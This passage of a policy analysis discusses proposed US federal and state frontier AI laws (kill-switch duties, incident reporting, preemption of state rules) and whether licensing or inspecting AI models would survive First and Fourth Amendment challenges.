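The AI Kill Switch Act would require no review before launch. It might not cover the model during its first year, because it applies only if the operator earned $500 million from the system in the previous year. Once the model was covered, the company would have to keep the ability to shut it down, which it couldn't do for copies on other people's computers. The Department of Homeland Security would therefore have to decide in its rules whether the company could publish a covered system's weights. If the department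 prohibited publication, a bill written for emergencies would also restrict open weights.

Lieu's bill probably wouldn't cover the Hugging Face break-in either, because the bill applies only to systems offered to third parties and to incidents that occur outside structured testing.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers that earn more than $500 million a year. Those companies must publish a safety plan and follow it. They generally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

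The Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods. That experience would help it coordinate a response to an attack on hospitals, but the office doesn't test or approve AI models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Financial supervisors are used to demanding documents from large companies and questioning them about the contents, so the new office may become the more active one.

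Illinois has passed its own frontier law, SB 315, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists three state frontier laws that the June draft could have overridden.

California and New York rely on disclosure and do not require approval before release. They also define catastrophe much as the FRONTIER Act does, so they do not cover harm that builds up slowly. States have mostly left such harm to other laws, such as those on consumer protection, discrimination and children's safety.

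### Who gets to override whom

Technology companies want one national rulebook. Their trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's forecast of how much state laws slow adoption.

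The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration still needs Congress or a court to do that.

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have imposed a three-year block on state rules about how companies build AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought this override of state rules would make it do more harm than good. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the override would also apply to a California law requiring summaries of training data and parts of another on labelling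 AI content.

The July FRONTIER text is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply ordinary laws that don't single out AI developers. The word "new" is likely to cause lawsuits because it could mean duties created after the act or any duty beyond those in the act.

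Timing is a bigger problem. The override would take effect immediately, but the under secretary would have 180 days to write the auditing rules. Developers would then have a year to comply, starting when the first auditor with room for a client received a licence. If licensing took six months, outside assessments might not begin until two years after Congress had displaced the state rules. An easy improvement would be to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready, as AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, asked in a response collected by Capitol Releases.

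Trahan's November revision would instead set a federal floor, overriding only weaker state laws. Lieu also wants a floor. A company could usually comply with several incident-reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest, so the industry's complaint about conflicting laws is weak there. The complaint would be much stronger if several states began to license models, because one slow state could delay a release across the country. Congress could reserve licensing for the federal government and let states require more disclosure.

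### Is publishing a model speech?

A law that requires people to get permission before speaking is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. The First Amendment objection to AI licensing is that developers express ideas through software and users have a right to receive a model's output.

Courts have accepted part of this argument. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, even when a professor wanted to post the source code online. A Ninth Circuit panel held in *Bernstein* (1999) that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to communicate.

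Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because programmers can read source code but nobody can read billions of parameters to find out what a developer thinks. Researchers do study weights, though, and publishing them is part of how scientists share their work. A court might protect that research and publication while still allowing a rule aimed at what the model does.

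The Second Circuit took this approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function and not its message. Similarly, Congress could restrict a model for its ability to take over a company's network, without objecting to any idea. The argument is weaker when the danger is information, such as instructions for making a virus. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion of information that is already public would help avoid a similar dispute.

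The Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a state that requires approval for films must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a judge. If courts applied this test to AI, a law that set no deadline for review and made developers prove safety would probably fail. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the secretary, but its 45-day provisional orders without ordinary court review look vulnerable. Anthropic's proposal to go to a judge first would be easier to defend.

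A regulator would have the most trouble with harmful persuasion. If it refused to license a model because the model might shift voters' opinions, officials would be judging political speech. This makes licensing a poor tool for addressing gradual changes in belief, even if someone learns to measure them. Fraud rules and research into how chatbots affect opinion would raise fewer problems.

Disclosure rules are easier to defend than licensing, but they can still be unlawful. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A safety test result is closer to the factual product information that governments can often require. Requiring a developer to give its opinion on whether AI threatens democracy would be legally riskier.

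Inspections raise a Fourth Amendment question. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, without first letting them object to a neutral official. The Court has recognised an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining, but may not extend it to AI. Bullock thinks the access to information that Anthropic's draft would give auditors has Fourth Amendment problems. The SAFE AI Act's proposal to have evaluators work permanently inside a company could raise the same issue. Congress could let developers challenge an unusual demand before a judge but require them to preserve the evidence in the meantime.
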